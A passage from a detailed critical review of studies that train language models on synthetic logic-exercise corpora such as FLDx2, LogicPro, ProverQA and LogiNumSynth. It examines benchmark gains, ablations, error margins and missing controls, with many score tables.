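The published claim of a 5-point gain on BBH comes from the 70B model prompted with three examples and no chain of thought. With three examples and a chain of thought, the same model gained only 1.5 points. It scored highest in that setting, so people who want correct answers would presumably use it. Before logic training, adding a chain of thought to the three examples raised the model's score by 21.7 points, far more than logic training did.

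The largest gain, 10.7 points, came with a chain of thought and no examples. As on GSM8K, this could be because the model learned how to format its answers. The 8B model fits this explanation less well. Its largest gain, 3.4 points, came with both examples and a chain of thought, where format should matter least. That gain is among the better evidence that the training improved something other than format.

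Both models scored so low on BBH without examples or a chain of thought, even after training, that the test can hardly have measured reasoning. Many BBH tasks have only a few possible answers, so a model that guessed in the right format would have scored higher.

### Why knowledge questions barely improved

The remaining benchmarks depend heavily on what a model already knows. The 70B model's scores were as follows:

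| Benchmark | What it asks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Questions about everyday life | 81.2 | 82.5 |
| HellaSwag | Which continuation of a text is most likely? | 69.2 | 69.6 |
| WinoGrande | Which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence? | 85.6 | 86.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Find the answer in a passage, if it has one | 38.5 | 40.1 |
| ARC, easy | School science questions | 89.1 | 89.4 |
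| ARC, challenge | Harder school science questions | 65.3 | 66.7 |
| OpenBookQA | Questions that apply elementary science facts | 41.4 | 42.8 |
| SciQ | Science exam questions | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 40.7 | 40.6 |

The 8B model's results were similar. Its largest gain was 2.7 points, on SQuAD 2.0, where the 70B model also made its largest gain in the group. SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, so practice at recognising insufficient premises might have helped, though nobody has tested this.

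One of the three reasons Morishita and colleagues gave for the small gains is that some questions test only knowledge, which the exercises don't teach. Their example is a question about which step begins photosynthesis. A model that doesn't know that chlorophyll captures light can't work out the answer by modus ponens. This explanation is convincing and fits the tiny changes on MMLU. A simpler explanation for SciQ is that a model that already scores 98.5% has almost no room to improve.

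The team also suggested that some questions do involve reasoning, but require knowledge too advanced for the model. Their example from GPQA asks for the average value of a measurement on a quantum particle. The calculation needs one standard formula and a little arithmetic, so it is not obvious that missing knowledge was the obstacle. A 70B model might well know the formula and make a mistake in applying it. The example is also wrong as printed. For the state given, $0.8|{\uparrow}\rangle + 0.6|{\downarrow}\rangle$, the average value of $10\sigma_z + 5\sigma_x$ is

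$$10(0.64-0.36) + 5(2 \times 0.8 \times 0.6) = 7.6$$

but the paper gives the answer as −0.7. Morishita and colleagues may have copied the question incorrectly or changed its numbers. Either way, it is weak support for their explanation.

Finally, they argued that multiple-choice questions can require a complicated procedure, in which the model reasons about each option separately and then compares the results. Their example was a question about which feature of a beaver is least critical to building a home in water: waterproof fur, webbed hind feet, sharp teeth or a flat tail. The team picked the teeth, reasoning that they have the least to do with water. But beavers cut wood with their teeth, and a sensible person might choose the fur because it plays no part in building. So a model could get this question wrong without reasoning badly.

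The benchmark scores don't fit this last explanation very well either. The 70B model gained 3.7 points on MMLU-Pro but only 0.8 on MMLU, which has fewer options per question. It also gained 5.1 points on LogiQA, another multiple-choice benchmark. The gains seem to depend more on what a question requires than on how many options it has. MMLU-Pro is harder than MMLU and may leave more room for reasoning to help, although the 8B model gained only 0.6 points on it.

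As a remedy, the team proposed combining the two main ways of making synthetic reasoning data. A model would first train on generated exercises in basic logic, then on realistic solutions written by a larger model. They did not test this hypothesis.

### How much depended on the corpus

Morishita and colleagues also trained both models on three older corpora using the same recipe. The table gives the gain or loss in points compared with the untrained model.

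| Group | Model | PARARULE-Plus | RuleTaker | FLD | FLDx2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 8B | 0.9 | 4.0 | 8.8 | 9.4 |
| | 70B | 0.3 | 4.0 | 8.3 | 8.7 |
| Natural language inference | 8B | 0.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| | 70B | −0.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Mathematics | 8B | −0.4 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| | 70B | −0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Code | 8B | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| | 70B | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
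| Commonsense and science | 8B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| | 70B | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| BBH, chain of thought, no examples | 8B | −0.1 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| | 70B | 0.0 | 9.1 | 9.8 | 10.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| | 70B | 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

Training on PARARULE-Plus had almost no effect except on the 70B model's code score, which rose by 3.0 points while the model's logic score rose by only 0.3. Up to half of the 6.2-point code gain from training on FLDx2 might therefore come from something other than better deduction, or from noise in the code tests.

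Training on RuleTaker, which has two deduction rules, produced less than half of FLDx2's gain on the logic benchmarks. It often came closer on tasks less similar to the training data. For the 70B model, it produced about two-thirds of FLDx2's gain in mathematics, three-quarters of its gain in code and 85% of its large gain on BBH without examples in the prompt. Those improvements apparently depended little on the variety in FLDx2. On MMLU-Pro, however, RuleTaker produced less than half of the 70B model's gain.

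The team concluded that FLDx2 gave the best results because it followed their design principles. It had the highest overall average for both models, but all the changes from FLD to FLDx2 together raised that average only from 64.2% to 64.4% with the 70B model and from 51.9% to 52.0% with the 8B. FLD was slightly ahead in mathematics at both sizes.

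## 2024: Do the ablations rule out surface-template learning?

Morishita and colleagues tested what each feature of FLDx2 contributes by training LLaMA-3.1-8B on five versions of the corpus, each with one feature removed or reduced. One version had a vocabulary of only 100 words, one had a single English expression for each formula, one had only single-step proofs, one had only two deduction rules (both for "if"), and one had no distractors. The team did not repeat the experiment with the 70B model, which produced the headline gains.

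If the 8B model had improved by learning particular sentence templates, a version trained on a single expression per formula should do worse on benchmarks that use other wording. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Training corpus | Logic | Natural language inference | Mathematics | Code | Commonsense and science | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 65.4 | 39.6 | 35.4 | 60.7 | 47.9 |
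| Full FLDx2 | 52.2 | 70.7 | 43.2 | 38.0 | 61.5 | 52.0 |
| 100-word vocabulary | 52.2 | 70.0 | 43.1 | 39.2 | 59.4 | 51.4 |
| One expression per formula | 52.2 | 70.3 | 42.8 | 38.4 | 59.5 | 51.3 |
| Single-step proofs | 51.5 | 69.6 | 43.1 | 38.7 | 59.5 | 51.1 |
| Two rules | 50.4 | 69.5 | 42.8 | 38.3 | 59.4 | 50.7 |
| No distractors | 49.9 | 71.1 | 43.1 | 38.1 | 59.3 | 50.6 |

### Wording and vocabulary

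When trained with one expression per formula, the model scored 52.2% on logic, the same as with dozens. Its gain in natural language inference, where people wrote most of the sentences, was 4.9 points instead of 5.3. So what the model learned was not tied to the templates in its training data. Morishita and colleagues found much the same with T5 in 2023. Their explanation was that T5 had already learned the different ways of saying "if" in pre-training, which seems even more likely for a far larger model.

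The logic average is a crude test of this, though. About 86% of the 8B model's logic gain came from the four program-generated tests, whose formulaic sentences resemble the exercises. The paper doesn't give the reduced versions' scores on each benchmark. Losing the gains on all five human-written tests would have lowered the average by about 1.3 points, which would have been hard to miss. But losing the whole gain on FOLIO alone would have lowered it by only 0.5 points, and a small rise on the generated tests could have hidden that.

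Cutting the vocabulary from about 100,000 words to 100 made no difference to logic either. But 100 words can still make a great many sentences. If half are nouns and half are adjectives, they allow 2,500 statements like "the teapot is magnetic" and over six million conditionals linking one such statement to another. A model can't memorise many of those, and it is unlikely to learn modus ponens as a rule about particular nouns. The result therefore shows that 100 words are enough, but it doesn't show whether the content needs to be arbitrary. Testing that would require training a model on exercises whose facts are all true, like Morishita's example about the Earth's seasons, so that it could often get the answer from memory.

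### Rules, distractors and proof length

The features that mattered for logic have more to do with deduction. Training on two rules instead of about 50 lowered logic scores by 1.8 points, and removing the distractors lowered them by 2.3. Both reduced corpora kept the full range of words and expressions, so neither drop is easy to explain if the model was only learning sentence patterns.

Distractors may have helped partly by stopping the model from using every fact it sees, as with T5, which would explain some of the loss from removing them. The natural language inference result fits this explanation. Those problems usually have a single premise, with no irrelevant facts to ignore, and accuracy on them rose slightly, to 71.1%, without distractors. If distractors had taught the model a general sense of when a conclusion doesn't follow, this score would probably have fallen.

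A model trained only on single-step proofs kept surprisingly much of the improvement, with 8.7 of the 9.4 points gained on logic and 3.5 of the 3.6 gained in mathematics. Perhaps LLaMA could already chain steps and mainly needed training to get each one right. The result also counts against one version of the format explanation, in which long proofs teach a model to write out long workings for arithmetic problems. A simpler version could still explain the gains, because single-step exercises also teach a model to write something relevant and then finish with a clear answer.

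At least 7.1 of the 9.4 points gained on logic remained after every ablation, so most of the improvement came either from something that all six versions of the corpus share or from features that can replace one another. All six have valid steps, the same layout, the same three labels and at least a rule or two for "if", and the ablations can't separate the effects of these shared features.

### Features that may replace one another

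Suppose a model must be trained on modus ponens in many different sentences before it stops tying the rule to particular wording. A corpus with 100,000 words and one expression per formula would supply that variety, and so would one with 100 words and dozens of expressions per formula. Removing either feature alone would then do no harm, but removing both might do a lot. The two zeros in the logic results are therefore consistent with both features being useless, but also with the model needing at least one of them.

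The older corpora give a rough idea of what happens when several features are missing at once. The separate ablations lowered the logic score by 0, 0, 0.7, 1.8 and 2.3 points, a total of 4.8. PARARULE-Plus falls short of FLDx2 on all five features, but it keeps some distractors and some longer proofs. If the losses added up, it would score less than 4.8 points below FLDx2, but it scored 8.5 points below. RuleTaker, which has the same limitations, scored 5.4 points below.

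Both gaps are larger than expected from the separate losses. This could be because the features partly replace one another, but the comparison can't establish that, since PARARULE-Plus and RuleTaker come from different generators and may have their own flaws.

### Is every principle indispensable?

Morishita and colleagues concluded that removing a feature almost always made the model worse and that each of their design principles is "indispensable". The overall averages seem to support this, since models trained on the reduced corpora all scored below the full corpus's 52.0%. But two of the reductions left the logic scores unchanged, so those scores don't support the conclusion.

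Most of the overall loss from reducing vocabulary or wording comes from commonsense and science questions. They account for about 0.5 of the 0.6 points lost with the small vocabulary and 0.5 of the 0.7 lost with one expression per formula. Models trained on the five reduced corpora all scored between 59.3% and 59.5% on these questions, about two points below full FLDx2 and also below the untrained model's 60.7%. The model trained on RuleTaker, which lacks most of the features at once, scored 61.3%. It would be very strange if removing any one feature lowered these scores by the same amount, while removing most of them did not.

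The paper does not explain the drop, but the published figures suggest that it isn't real. The overall average weights 38 benchmark scores equally: nine for logic, five for mathematics, five for code, four for natural language inference, nine for commonsense and science, four for BBH and two for the MMLU tests. Weighting the group averages by these counts reproduces the published overall average for the untrained model and all four full corpora, but not for any of the five reduced corpora. For those five, the calculation works to within rounding if the commonsense and science group has only eight scores.

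| Reduced corpus | Published overall | Calculated with nine commonsense and science scores | Calculated with eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-word vocabulary | 51.4 | 51.56 | 51.35 |
| One expression per formula | 51.3 | 51.51 | 51.29 |
| Single-step proofs | 51.1 | 51.35 | 51.13 |
| Two rules | 50.7 | 50.89 | 50.66 |
| No distractors | 50.6 | 50.86 | 50.64 |

The averages for the reduced corpora probably leave out one benchmark that the average for full FLDx2 includes, most likely WinoGrande. The 8B model scored 78.1% on WinoGrande after training on full FLDx2. Without that score, its commonsense and science average falls from 61.5% to 59.4%, in the middle of the range for the reduced corpora. Leaving out CommonsenseQA instead gives 59.8%, and leaving out the easy ARC questions gives 58.6%. Leaving out any of the other six benchmarks matches the reduced-corpus averages less well. Before training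 on FLDx2, the model averaged 58.6% without WinoGrande, so the reduced corpora would have helped a little, as full FLDx2 did.

This is an inference from rounded scores, and the team could easily check it against the raw results. If it is right, a fair comparison should use an overall average of 51.3% for full FLDx2. Reducing the vocabulary or the variety of wording then doesn't lower the overall average, while using single-step proofs lowers it by about 0.2 points and removing rules or distractors lowers it by 0.6 or 0.7. The conclusion doesn't depend on identifying the missing benchmark correctly. Without the commonsense and science group, the averages are 49.0% for full FLDx2, 49.1% with the small vocabulary, 49.0% with one expression per formula, 48.8% with single-step proofs, 48.3% with two rules and 48.2% with no distractors. The untrained model averages 43.9%.

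The claim that removing a feature almost always hurts is also too strong. The reduced corpora did worse than full FLDx2 in 30 of 50 comparisons, better in 17 and equally well in three. This count treats each BBH setting and each MMLU test separately and leaves out commonsense and science. All five reduced corpora did better than full FLDx2 on code.

In the team's favour, full FLDx2 beat every reduced version by 0.3 to 1.3 points in mathematics, on MMLU-Pro and on BBH with solved examples and a chain of thought. A consistent pattern on hard tests deserves some weight, but all five comparisons share the same full model, so one slightly lucky result for that model would produce the same pattern. The principles also have support that doesn't depend on the ablations. The team's Japanese summary, *大規模言語モデルに推論を教えるための人工論理推論コーパスを用いたアプローチ* (森下, 森尾 and colleagues, 2026), traces them to symbolic logic,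 philosophical writing, earlier studies and preliminary experiments. These are good reasons to include all the features in a corpus, but they aren't evidence that removing each one would make the model worse.

### What the error bars measure

A difference of 0.7 points could be noise, depending on how much scores vary between training runs. The ablation table gives margins of only 0.1 points for the logic averages. If scores really varied that little between runs, even the small differences would be reliable.

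But as shown earlier, the untrained 70B model's margin on GSM8K is the same size as the sampling error, the uncertainty from having only 1,319 questions. The table makes the same comparison, in percentage points, for both models and all three prompts.

| Model and prompt | Untrained, published | Untrained, sampling error | FLDx2, published | FLDx2, sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, standard | 1.4 | 1.38 | 0.5 | 1.37 |
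| 8B, chain of thought | 1.4 | 1.38 | 0.5 | 1.37 |
| 8B, chain of thought, no examples | 1.3 | 1.35 | 0.5 | 1.38 |
| 70B, standard | 1.1 | 1.08 | 0.4 | 1.03 |
| 70B, chain of thought | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0.4 | 1.09 |
| 70B, chain of thought, no examples | 1.3 | 1.31 | 0.5 | 1.22 |

The untrained models' margins match the sampling error in all six cases, and the trained models' margins are a little over a third of it. Dividing the sampling error by the square root of five, as one might for an average of five runs, gives 0.5 to 0.6. This is close to the published values but usually slightly above them, so the exact method is unclear. But the trained margins are a similar fraction of the untrained ones on most other benchmarks too, and real differences between training runs would be unlikely to be so regular.

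Two details also suggest that the margins came from the evaluation software rather than from comparing five training runs. First, the margin for SQuAD 2.0 is 0.0 for both models, before and after training. Five runs would be very unlikely to agree that closely on a test where training moved the 8B model's score by 2.7 points. Second, the code scores have no margins. The team used a different evaluation program for code, which would explain the missing margins if the software produced the others. If the margins came from comparing five runs, the team could have calculated them for code just as easily.

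This is all inference, but it suggests that the published margins contain little or no information about variation between runs. The scores offer only a hint of how large that variation is. Across full FLDx2 and its five reduced versions, code scores ranged from 38.0% to 39.2%, and BBH scores without examples or a chain of thought ranged from 10.4% to 12.8%. None of the design principles explains why a 100-word vocabulary should give the best code score. If that was chance, changes of about a point in a group average may mean little.

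On that basis, the 0.7-point loss on logic from single-step proofs could easily be noise. The losses of 1.8 and 2.3 points from removing rules and distractors are probably real, but we can't estimate how likely that is without the scores of the individual runs. The full logic gain of 9.4 points is far too large to be noise.

### PARARULE-Plus as a control

The ablations leave open whether the gains come from the exercises' layout or from a few hundred extra training steps on almost any data. The study's closest control for both is PARARULE-Plus, which has similar exercises. Training on it with the same recipe raised the 8B model's overall average only from 47.9% to 48.1%.

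The BBH results without solved examples are the most useful here because they are so sensitive to format. After training on PARARULE-Plus, the 8B model's score stayed at 8.2% without a chain of thought and went from 36.5% to 36.4% with one. If any set of short logic exercises ending in a label could teach a model how to present its answers, the scores should have improved. This is the study's best evidence that neither format nor fine-tuning itself explains everything.

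RuleTaker makes the evidence harder to interpret. The team's comparison of corpora gives RuleTaker and PARARULE-Plus identical entries for vocabulary, distractors, rules, steps and expressions. Yet RuleTaker raised the 8B model's overall average to 50.1%, and its score on BBH without examples or a chain of thought to 13.7%, the highest of any corpus. Something not on the list therefore accounts for the 2.0-point difference between the two corpora's overall averages, which is larger than the contribution of any single feature in the ablations, even taking the published averages at face value. It could be the proof layout, the mix of labels or the difficulty of the exercises. Until someone identifies it, the failure of PARARULE-Plus can't rule out format as the source of the gains, because RuleTaker and FLDx2 might teach a useful habit of presentation that PARARULE-Plus doesn't.

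Another possibility is that PARARULE-Plus hardly changed the model. If its exercises were easy, LLaMA would soon have got most of them right, and the error that drives training would have become very small. The Recall Adam penalty would then have kept the weights close to where they started. FLDx2's exercises are harder, so they would have kept moving the weights away. The results fit this guess. With the penalty, none of the 8B model's group averages moved by more than 0.9 points, whereas without it the same exercises cut one BBH score from 36.5% to 6.3%. The two corpora may therefore have changed the model by different amounts, despite equal numbers of updates. Measuring how far the weights had moved after training on each corpus would show whether they did.

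The 70B control may also be weaker evidence than it looks. After training on PARARULE-Plus, the 70B model's error margins are 0.4 points for logic and 0.5 for mathematics, the same as before training. After FLDx2, they are 0.1 and 0.2. If the margins shrink as the number of runs grows, the 70B model may have been trained on PARARULE-Plus only once. The 3.0-point rise in its code score, which seemed to suggest that code scores can improve without better deduction, could then be one unusual result.

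### A changed tendency to answer "neutral"

The 70B model's corrected answers to logic problems raised the possibility that training had only changed how readily the model answered "neutral". Counting the two corrected SNLI answers, five of the six published cases involve that label. The exception is the problem about the choir at a baseball game.

A change in this tendency could raise scores considerably. On a hypothetical test with 100 problems of each kind, a language model that often answers "neutral" might get 40 of the entailments, 40 of the contradictions and 95 of the neutral problems right, for a score of 58%. If it answered "neutral" less readily, it might get 70, 70 and 76 right, for a score of 72%. Under the standard bell-curve model of such judgments, both sets of results are compatible with exactly the same ability to tell the three cases apart, and differ only in how much evidence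 it takes for the language model to give an answer other than "neutral". Training on FLDx2 might well shift that threshold.

The ablations don't test whether training merely shifted the model's threshold for choosing between "neutral" and the other labels, because all the reduced corpora presumably kept the same mix of labels. Such a shift would also explain why most of the logic gain survived each reduction. Breaking the scores down by label would check this without new training. If accuracy rose on the neutral problems as well as on the others, a shifted threshold could not fully explain the gain.

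The best reply for now comes from tests that have no neutral label, where a change in how often the model answers "neutral" can't explain the gains. The 8B model gained most on AbductionRules, where the task is to supply a missing fact. Scores also rose on arithmetic word problems, where the answer is a number. AbductionRules resembles the training exercises, though, so its gain could have a different surface explanation.

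The improvement on code is good evidence that the model learned more than English templates, since Python functions have almost nothing in common with the English sentences in the corpus. But the improvement didn't depend on what makes FLDx2 a richer logic corpus, because the 8B model did as well at code after training on two rules as after training on 50. Either a small amount of deduction is enough to help with programming, or the help comes from something more general, such as learning to stop at the right place.

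### Missing controls

Four further experiments, none of which the 2024 paper reports, would separate these explanations much better than the ablations do.

One ablation would randomly reassign the labels "proved", "disproved" and "unknown" in FLDx2, keeping a third of each. The model would still learn the layout and the three possible answers, but not which answer is right. If most of the gains on inference tests survived, they probably came from a change in how the model uses labels. Reinforcement learning researchers have since run a similar check by assigning rewards at random.

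Shuffled labels would leave the proofs intact, so the team would also need a corpus of invalid proofs. In the teapot exercise, the program might replace "the heron sings" in the proof with a conclusion from an unrelated exercise. This would break the proof's logic but preserve its length and style. Since training on invalid proofs might damage a model, it would help to use several corpora, with say 0%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the proofs spoiled. If scores fell steadily as the share of spoiled proofs rose, valid steps would explain some of the improvement. If a model trained only on spoiled proofs still outscored one without the extra training, something other than validity must be helping too.

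The most obvious omission is a control with ordinary fine-tuning. Another copy of LLaMA could be trained on 100,000 questions about ordinary passages, each with some working and a short answer, using the same number of tokens and updates and the same penalty. The questions should be hard enough to move the weights about as far as FLDx2 does, to avoid the problem with PARARULE-Plus. A clear advantage for FLDx2 over this control would be much stronger evidence than an advantage over LLaMA without extra training, especially in mathematics and code.

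Finally, nobody removed more than one feature at a time. Testing every combination of the five would take 32 corpora, but two more would answer most of the question. The first would have both a 100-word vocabulary and a single expression per formula. If a model trained on it still scored about 52% on logic, surface variety would be unnecessary, whereas a sharp fall would show that each kind of variety had compensated for the loss of the other. The second corpus would lack all five features and would show how well a model does when trained on exercises from FLDx2's own generator with two rules, one step and no distractors. If it did much better than a model trained on PARARULE-Plus, the unexplained difference would lie in how the exercises are presented or labelled, not in the design principles.

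The compute required would probably have been modest. All the experiments, including preliminary ones and the 70B runs, which use far more compute, took about a week on 128 Nvidia H100 GPUs, and each 8B run involved only 390 updates.

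## 2024 to 2026: Supervised training on other generated logic data

The ALT results all come from the Hitachi group that wrote the corpus. Since 2024, at least four other groups have trained models on generated logic exercises and tested them on outside benchmarks, and two of these groups used FLD itself. None of the four repeated the ALT recipe of FLDx2, base LLaMA models and Recall Adam, so their experiments test whether such exercises improve reasoning in general but don't check the published ALT scores.

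### FLD in other hands

Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *LogicPro*, trained models on FLD to compare it with their own dataset. Their experiment comes close to the ordinary fine-tuning control that the ALT study lacked. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on a base mix of 100,000 general instruction examples and LogiCoT, a set of logic questions with worked answers. Other copies got the same mix plus a synthetic corpus. Any gain from adding FLD is therefore measured against a model that has already practised answering questions. Another language model marked the answers against a reference, so a correct answer was less likely to lose marks for its layout.

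The table gives percentage scores for Qwen2-7B, a model from Alibaba. The last column shows the scores when training adds seven older logic corpora at once. These include FLD and RuleTaker and contain about 1.8 million exercises in total.

| Benchmark | Base mix | With FLD | With seven corpora |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 39.0 | 45.6 | 60.5 |
| ProofWriter (a successor to RuleTaker) | 28.2 | 37.3 | 67.9 |
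| LogicBench (generated logic questions) | 68.0 | 69.5 | 92.8 |
| Multi-LogiEval (multi-step logic questions) | 52.9 | 50.5 | 65.7 |
| BoardgameQA (reasoning with conflicting information) | 42.4 | 34.9 | 48.4 |
| AR-LSAT | 16.8 | 14.8 | 15.2 |
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 65.3 | 68.3 | 63.6 |
| BBH | 41.4 | 42.0 | 43.1 |
| GSM8K | 79.4 | 80.0 | 79.2 |
| MATH | 40.9 | 40.6 | 39.9 |
| Published average | 43.1 | 43.8 | 47.1 |

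FLD raised the average by 0.7 points, whereas Morishita and colleagues had reported a gain of about 4 points for the 8B LLaMA trained on it. The published average counts each of BBH's 27 tasks separately, so BBH makes up three-quarters of it, but weighting the ten benchmarks equally still gives a gain of only 0.9 points. FLD helped on FOLIO and ProofWriter but made almost no difference on mathematics.

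The same split was wider when Qwen2-7B was trained on seven corpora. Its score on FOLIO, which was not among the corpora, rose by 21.5 points, while its scores on GSM8K and MATH fell slightly. ProofWriter and LogicBench were among the corpora, so the high scores on those two are not evidence of transfer. Training on a large and varied set of logic data seems to have made the model much better at logic problems written by people, but no better at mathematics.

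The 7.5-point drop on BoardgameQA is probably not due to chance, since FLD also produced the lowest BoardgameQA score of any single corpus for both larger models, Qwen2-72B and Llama-3-70B. In FLD, no additional fact can overturn a valid proof. BoardgameQA includes conflicting information, so a model has to decide which of two arguments to accept, and practice at strict deduction may teach it to accept the first one it finds.

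The recipe may also have put FLD at a disadvantage. Jiang and colleagues made three passes over the data and didn't use Recall Adam, without which LLaMA had got worse at mathematics after training on PARARULE-Plus. Llama-3-8B showed signs of similar damage, scoring 64.6% on GSM8K after training with FLD, lower than with any of the other corpora. The base-mix model may also have learned from LogiCoT some of what it could have learned from FLD. So this experiment suggests that the ALT gains depend on the training recipe or the baseline, but it doesn't show that the reported gains were wrong.

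Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 9,500 FLD exercises and 3,200 from ProntoQA, a corpus of short proofs built from sentences like "every A is a B". They call the first corpus FLD but cite the 2024 paper, so it could be either version. On new FLD exercises, the model's answer accuracy rose from 31.7% to 67.5%. The share of its solutions in which every step was valid rose from 4.5% to 40.9%, about three times DeepSeek-R1's share. But the share with no irrelevant step fell from 17.4% to 8.5%.

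The gains were less impressive outside the training corpora. Training raised the FOLIO score from 54.7% to 57.1%, or five more problems out of 203, but the untrained model scored 58.8% when prompted to reason partly in logical symbols. On Multi-LogiEval, training raised the score from 40.5% to 71.3%, but the questions have only two possible answers, so the untrained model started below the 50% expected from guessing. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt raised the untrained model's score to 59.4%. For Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, examples alone raised the score from 37.0% to 61.3%, and training raised it only to 64.3%.

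The figures above are for training on solutions in ordinary English. Zhou and colleagues also trained Llama on three styles of symbolic solution to the same kinds of exercise, and it scored 56.2%, 54.7% and 48.3% on FOLIO. If practising the deduction were enough, all four versions should have helped. But the symbolic versions also require the model to translate between English and symbols, and translation errors could have cancelled out an improvement in logic.

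### Who writes the reasoning?

A program wrote FLD's proofs, so a model trained on them can't pick up knowledge or useful patterns from another model. In LogicPro, by contrast, a language model wrote the explanations. Jiang and colleagues built this dataset from 2,360 problems on LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. GPT-4 generated inputs for each problem, and a language model turned each problem and input into a question in words. Running a Python solution gave the correct answer and some intermediate values. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct then used these values to write an explanation. In one example, the question is how many ways there are to climb 22 stairs in steps of one or two, and the explanation repeatedly adds the two previous counts until it reaches 28,657. The dataset has 540,000 questions.

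Adding LogicPro to the base mix raised Qwen2-7B's average by 8.1 points, far more than adding FLD did. Jiang and colleagues presented this as evidence that programs are a useful source of logic. But the two datasets also differ in size, wording and, most importantly, the source of the reasoning. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on half a million explanations from a 70-billion-parameter model may improve it regardless of what the explanations are about.

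In one ablation, they had the 70B model explain the same questions without the program's intermediate values, which gives an idea of how much those values matter.

| Added to the base mix | Average | BBH | FOLIO | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.1 | 41.4 | 39.0 | 79.4 | 40.9 |
| Original LeetCode problems and code | 42.2 | 41.0 | 38.2 | 79.7 | 40.6 |
| Questions explained without the program's values | 49.0 | 48.2 | 50.7 | 80.5 | 40.1 |
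| Questions explained with the program's values | 51.2 | 50.9 | 46.1 | 81.5 | 41.6 |

The gain was still 5.9 points, compared with 8.1, when the explanations did not use the program. For Llama-3-8B, including the program's values added only 1.1 points. The questions still came from programming problems, which may account for some of the gain. Adding only the original problems and code produced no gain, but there were just 2,360 of them, a very small addition.

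The program's values don't guarantee good reasoning either. In one published example, the task is to decide whether the numbers 9, 5, 8 and 2 can be combined to make 24. The explanation rejects 14 + 8 = 22 as "too high", although it is below 24. After several other dead ends, it reaches a correct calculation by citing "the given intermediate variables", which the question doesn't contain. Unlike the proofs in FLD, whose steps follow logically, this text trains a model to claim that it was given the solution when it wasn't.

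Results from larger models give some evidence that LogicPro does more than pass on a stronger model's ability. Qwen2-72B and Llama-3-70B, which are about as big as the model that wrote LogicPro's explanations, scored 6.8 and 6.0 points higher on average after training on LogicPro than after training on FLD. They could still have benefited from imitating the style of a model trained to follow instructions. A fairer comparison would use the same 70B model to rewrite FLD's proofs as explanations, so that the two datasets differed mainly in the source of their logic.

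In *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2025) generate logic problems using a language model for the wording and a theorem prover for the logic. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct first writes a short story about a character. The theorem prover Prover9 works out which facts follow from which, and Llama then expresses the facts and rules in terms of the story, as in "Sawyer is either a musician or a poet, but not both." The resulting dataset, ProverQA, reads much more naturally than FLD.

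Separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were trained on ProverQA, ProofWriter, and FOLIO's training set. The table gives their scores in percent, along with the original model's scores with and without a chain of thought.

| Training | ProverQA, easy | ProntoQA | ProofWriter | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, answering directly | 46.6 | 50.4 | 43.8 | 54.3 |
| None, with a chain of thought | 75.6 | 79.6 | 56.8 | 63.6 |
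| FOLIO | 53.2 | 63.4 | 42.8 | 70.0 |
| ProofWriter | 44.6 | 92.0 | 71.7 | 50.0 |
| ProverQA | 97.0 | 88.4 | 65.7 | 68.6 |

ProverQA was the only training set that improved every score. It raised accuracy by 8.8 points on ProntoQA and ProofWriter and by 5.0 on FOLIO, compared with the untrained model using a chain of thought. The FOLIO scores are consistent with a test of 140 problems, so the gain there is about seven problems.

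Qi and colleagues concluded that the older datasets have limited value for teaching reasoning. However, FOLIO has no worked solutions. After training on it, Llama's scores on the other tests were mostly close to those of the untrained model answering directly, so the trained model may have stopped writing out its working. If so, the comparison is better evidence for the benefit of worked solutions than for the benefit of natural wording or varied logic. This explanation doesn't account for ProverQA's advantage over the untrained model with a chain of thought, but there was no control trained on worked solutions in another subject.

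### Adding arithmetic to the logic

*LogiNumSynth* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a generator whose exercises combine deduction with arithmetic. Each exercise describes people, their relationships and their numerical attributes. A rule can establish a new relationship or calculate a new value, for example by multiplying one attribute by 3 and subtracting 9, or by taking the larger of two results. The question asks for the value of one person's attribute. In a published example, the first rule gives Hetty's "legal" value as −95 × 33 − 16 = −3,151, and the second adds −46 to get her "willing" value, −3,197.

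The generator works backwards from the question. It creates a rule that would answer the question, then adds facts or further rules to satisfy that rule's conditions, until the proof is deep enough. It rejects anything that would give one attribute two different values, adds distractors, and fills in templates. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, then makes the sentences more fluent. The only logical words are "and" and "if", so the deduction is a series of modus ponens steps, much as in RuleTaker.

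Liu and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on sets of 5,000 exercises. They trained on short proofs with numbers from −100 to 100 for the mathematics benchmarks, and on proofs of four to six steps with numbers from 1 to 10 for the other benchmarks. The table gives all scores on outside benchmarks in percent.

| Benchmark | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
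|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 35.5 | 37.4 | 88.8 | 89.2 |
| MATH | 27.3 | 28.6 | 67.2 | 67.8 |
| MathQA | 22.2 | 23.0 | 66.5 | 66.8 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 61.0 | 61.7 | 94.3 | 95.3 |
| MAWPS (word problems) | 74.7 | 75.8 | 94.0 | 94.5 |
| AIME (competition problems) | 2.9 | 4.2 | 24.5 | 25.6 |
| RuleTaker | 46.2 | 46.6 | 70.3 | 71.9 |
| ProofWriter | 24.8 | 25.8 | 75.3 | 79.5 |
| FOLIO | 35.5 | 36.0 | 52.4 | 62.6 |
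| FLD | 32.6 | 32.9 | 60.2 | 63.9 |
| LogiQA | 12.9 | 23.4 | 56.4 | 58.1 |
| ReClor | 28.4 | 30.2 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
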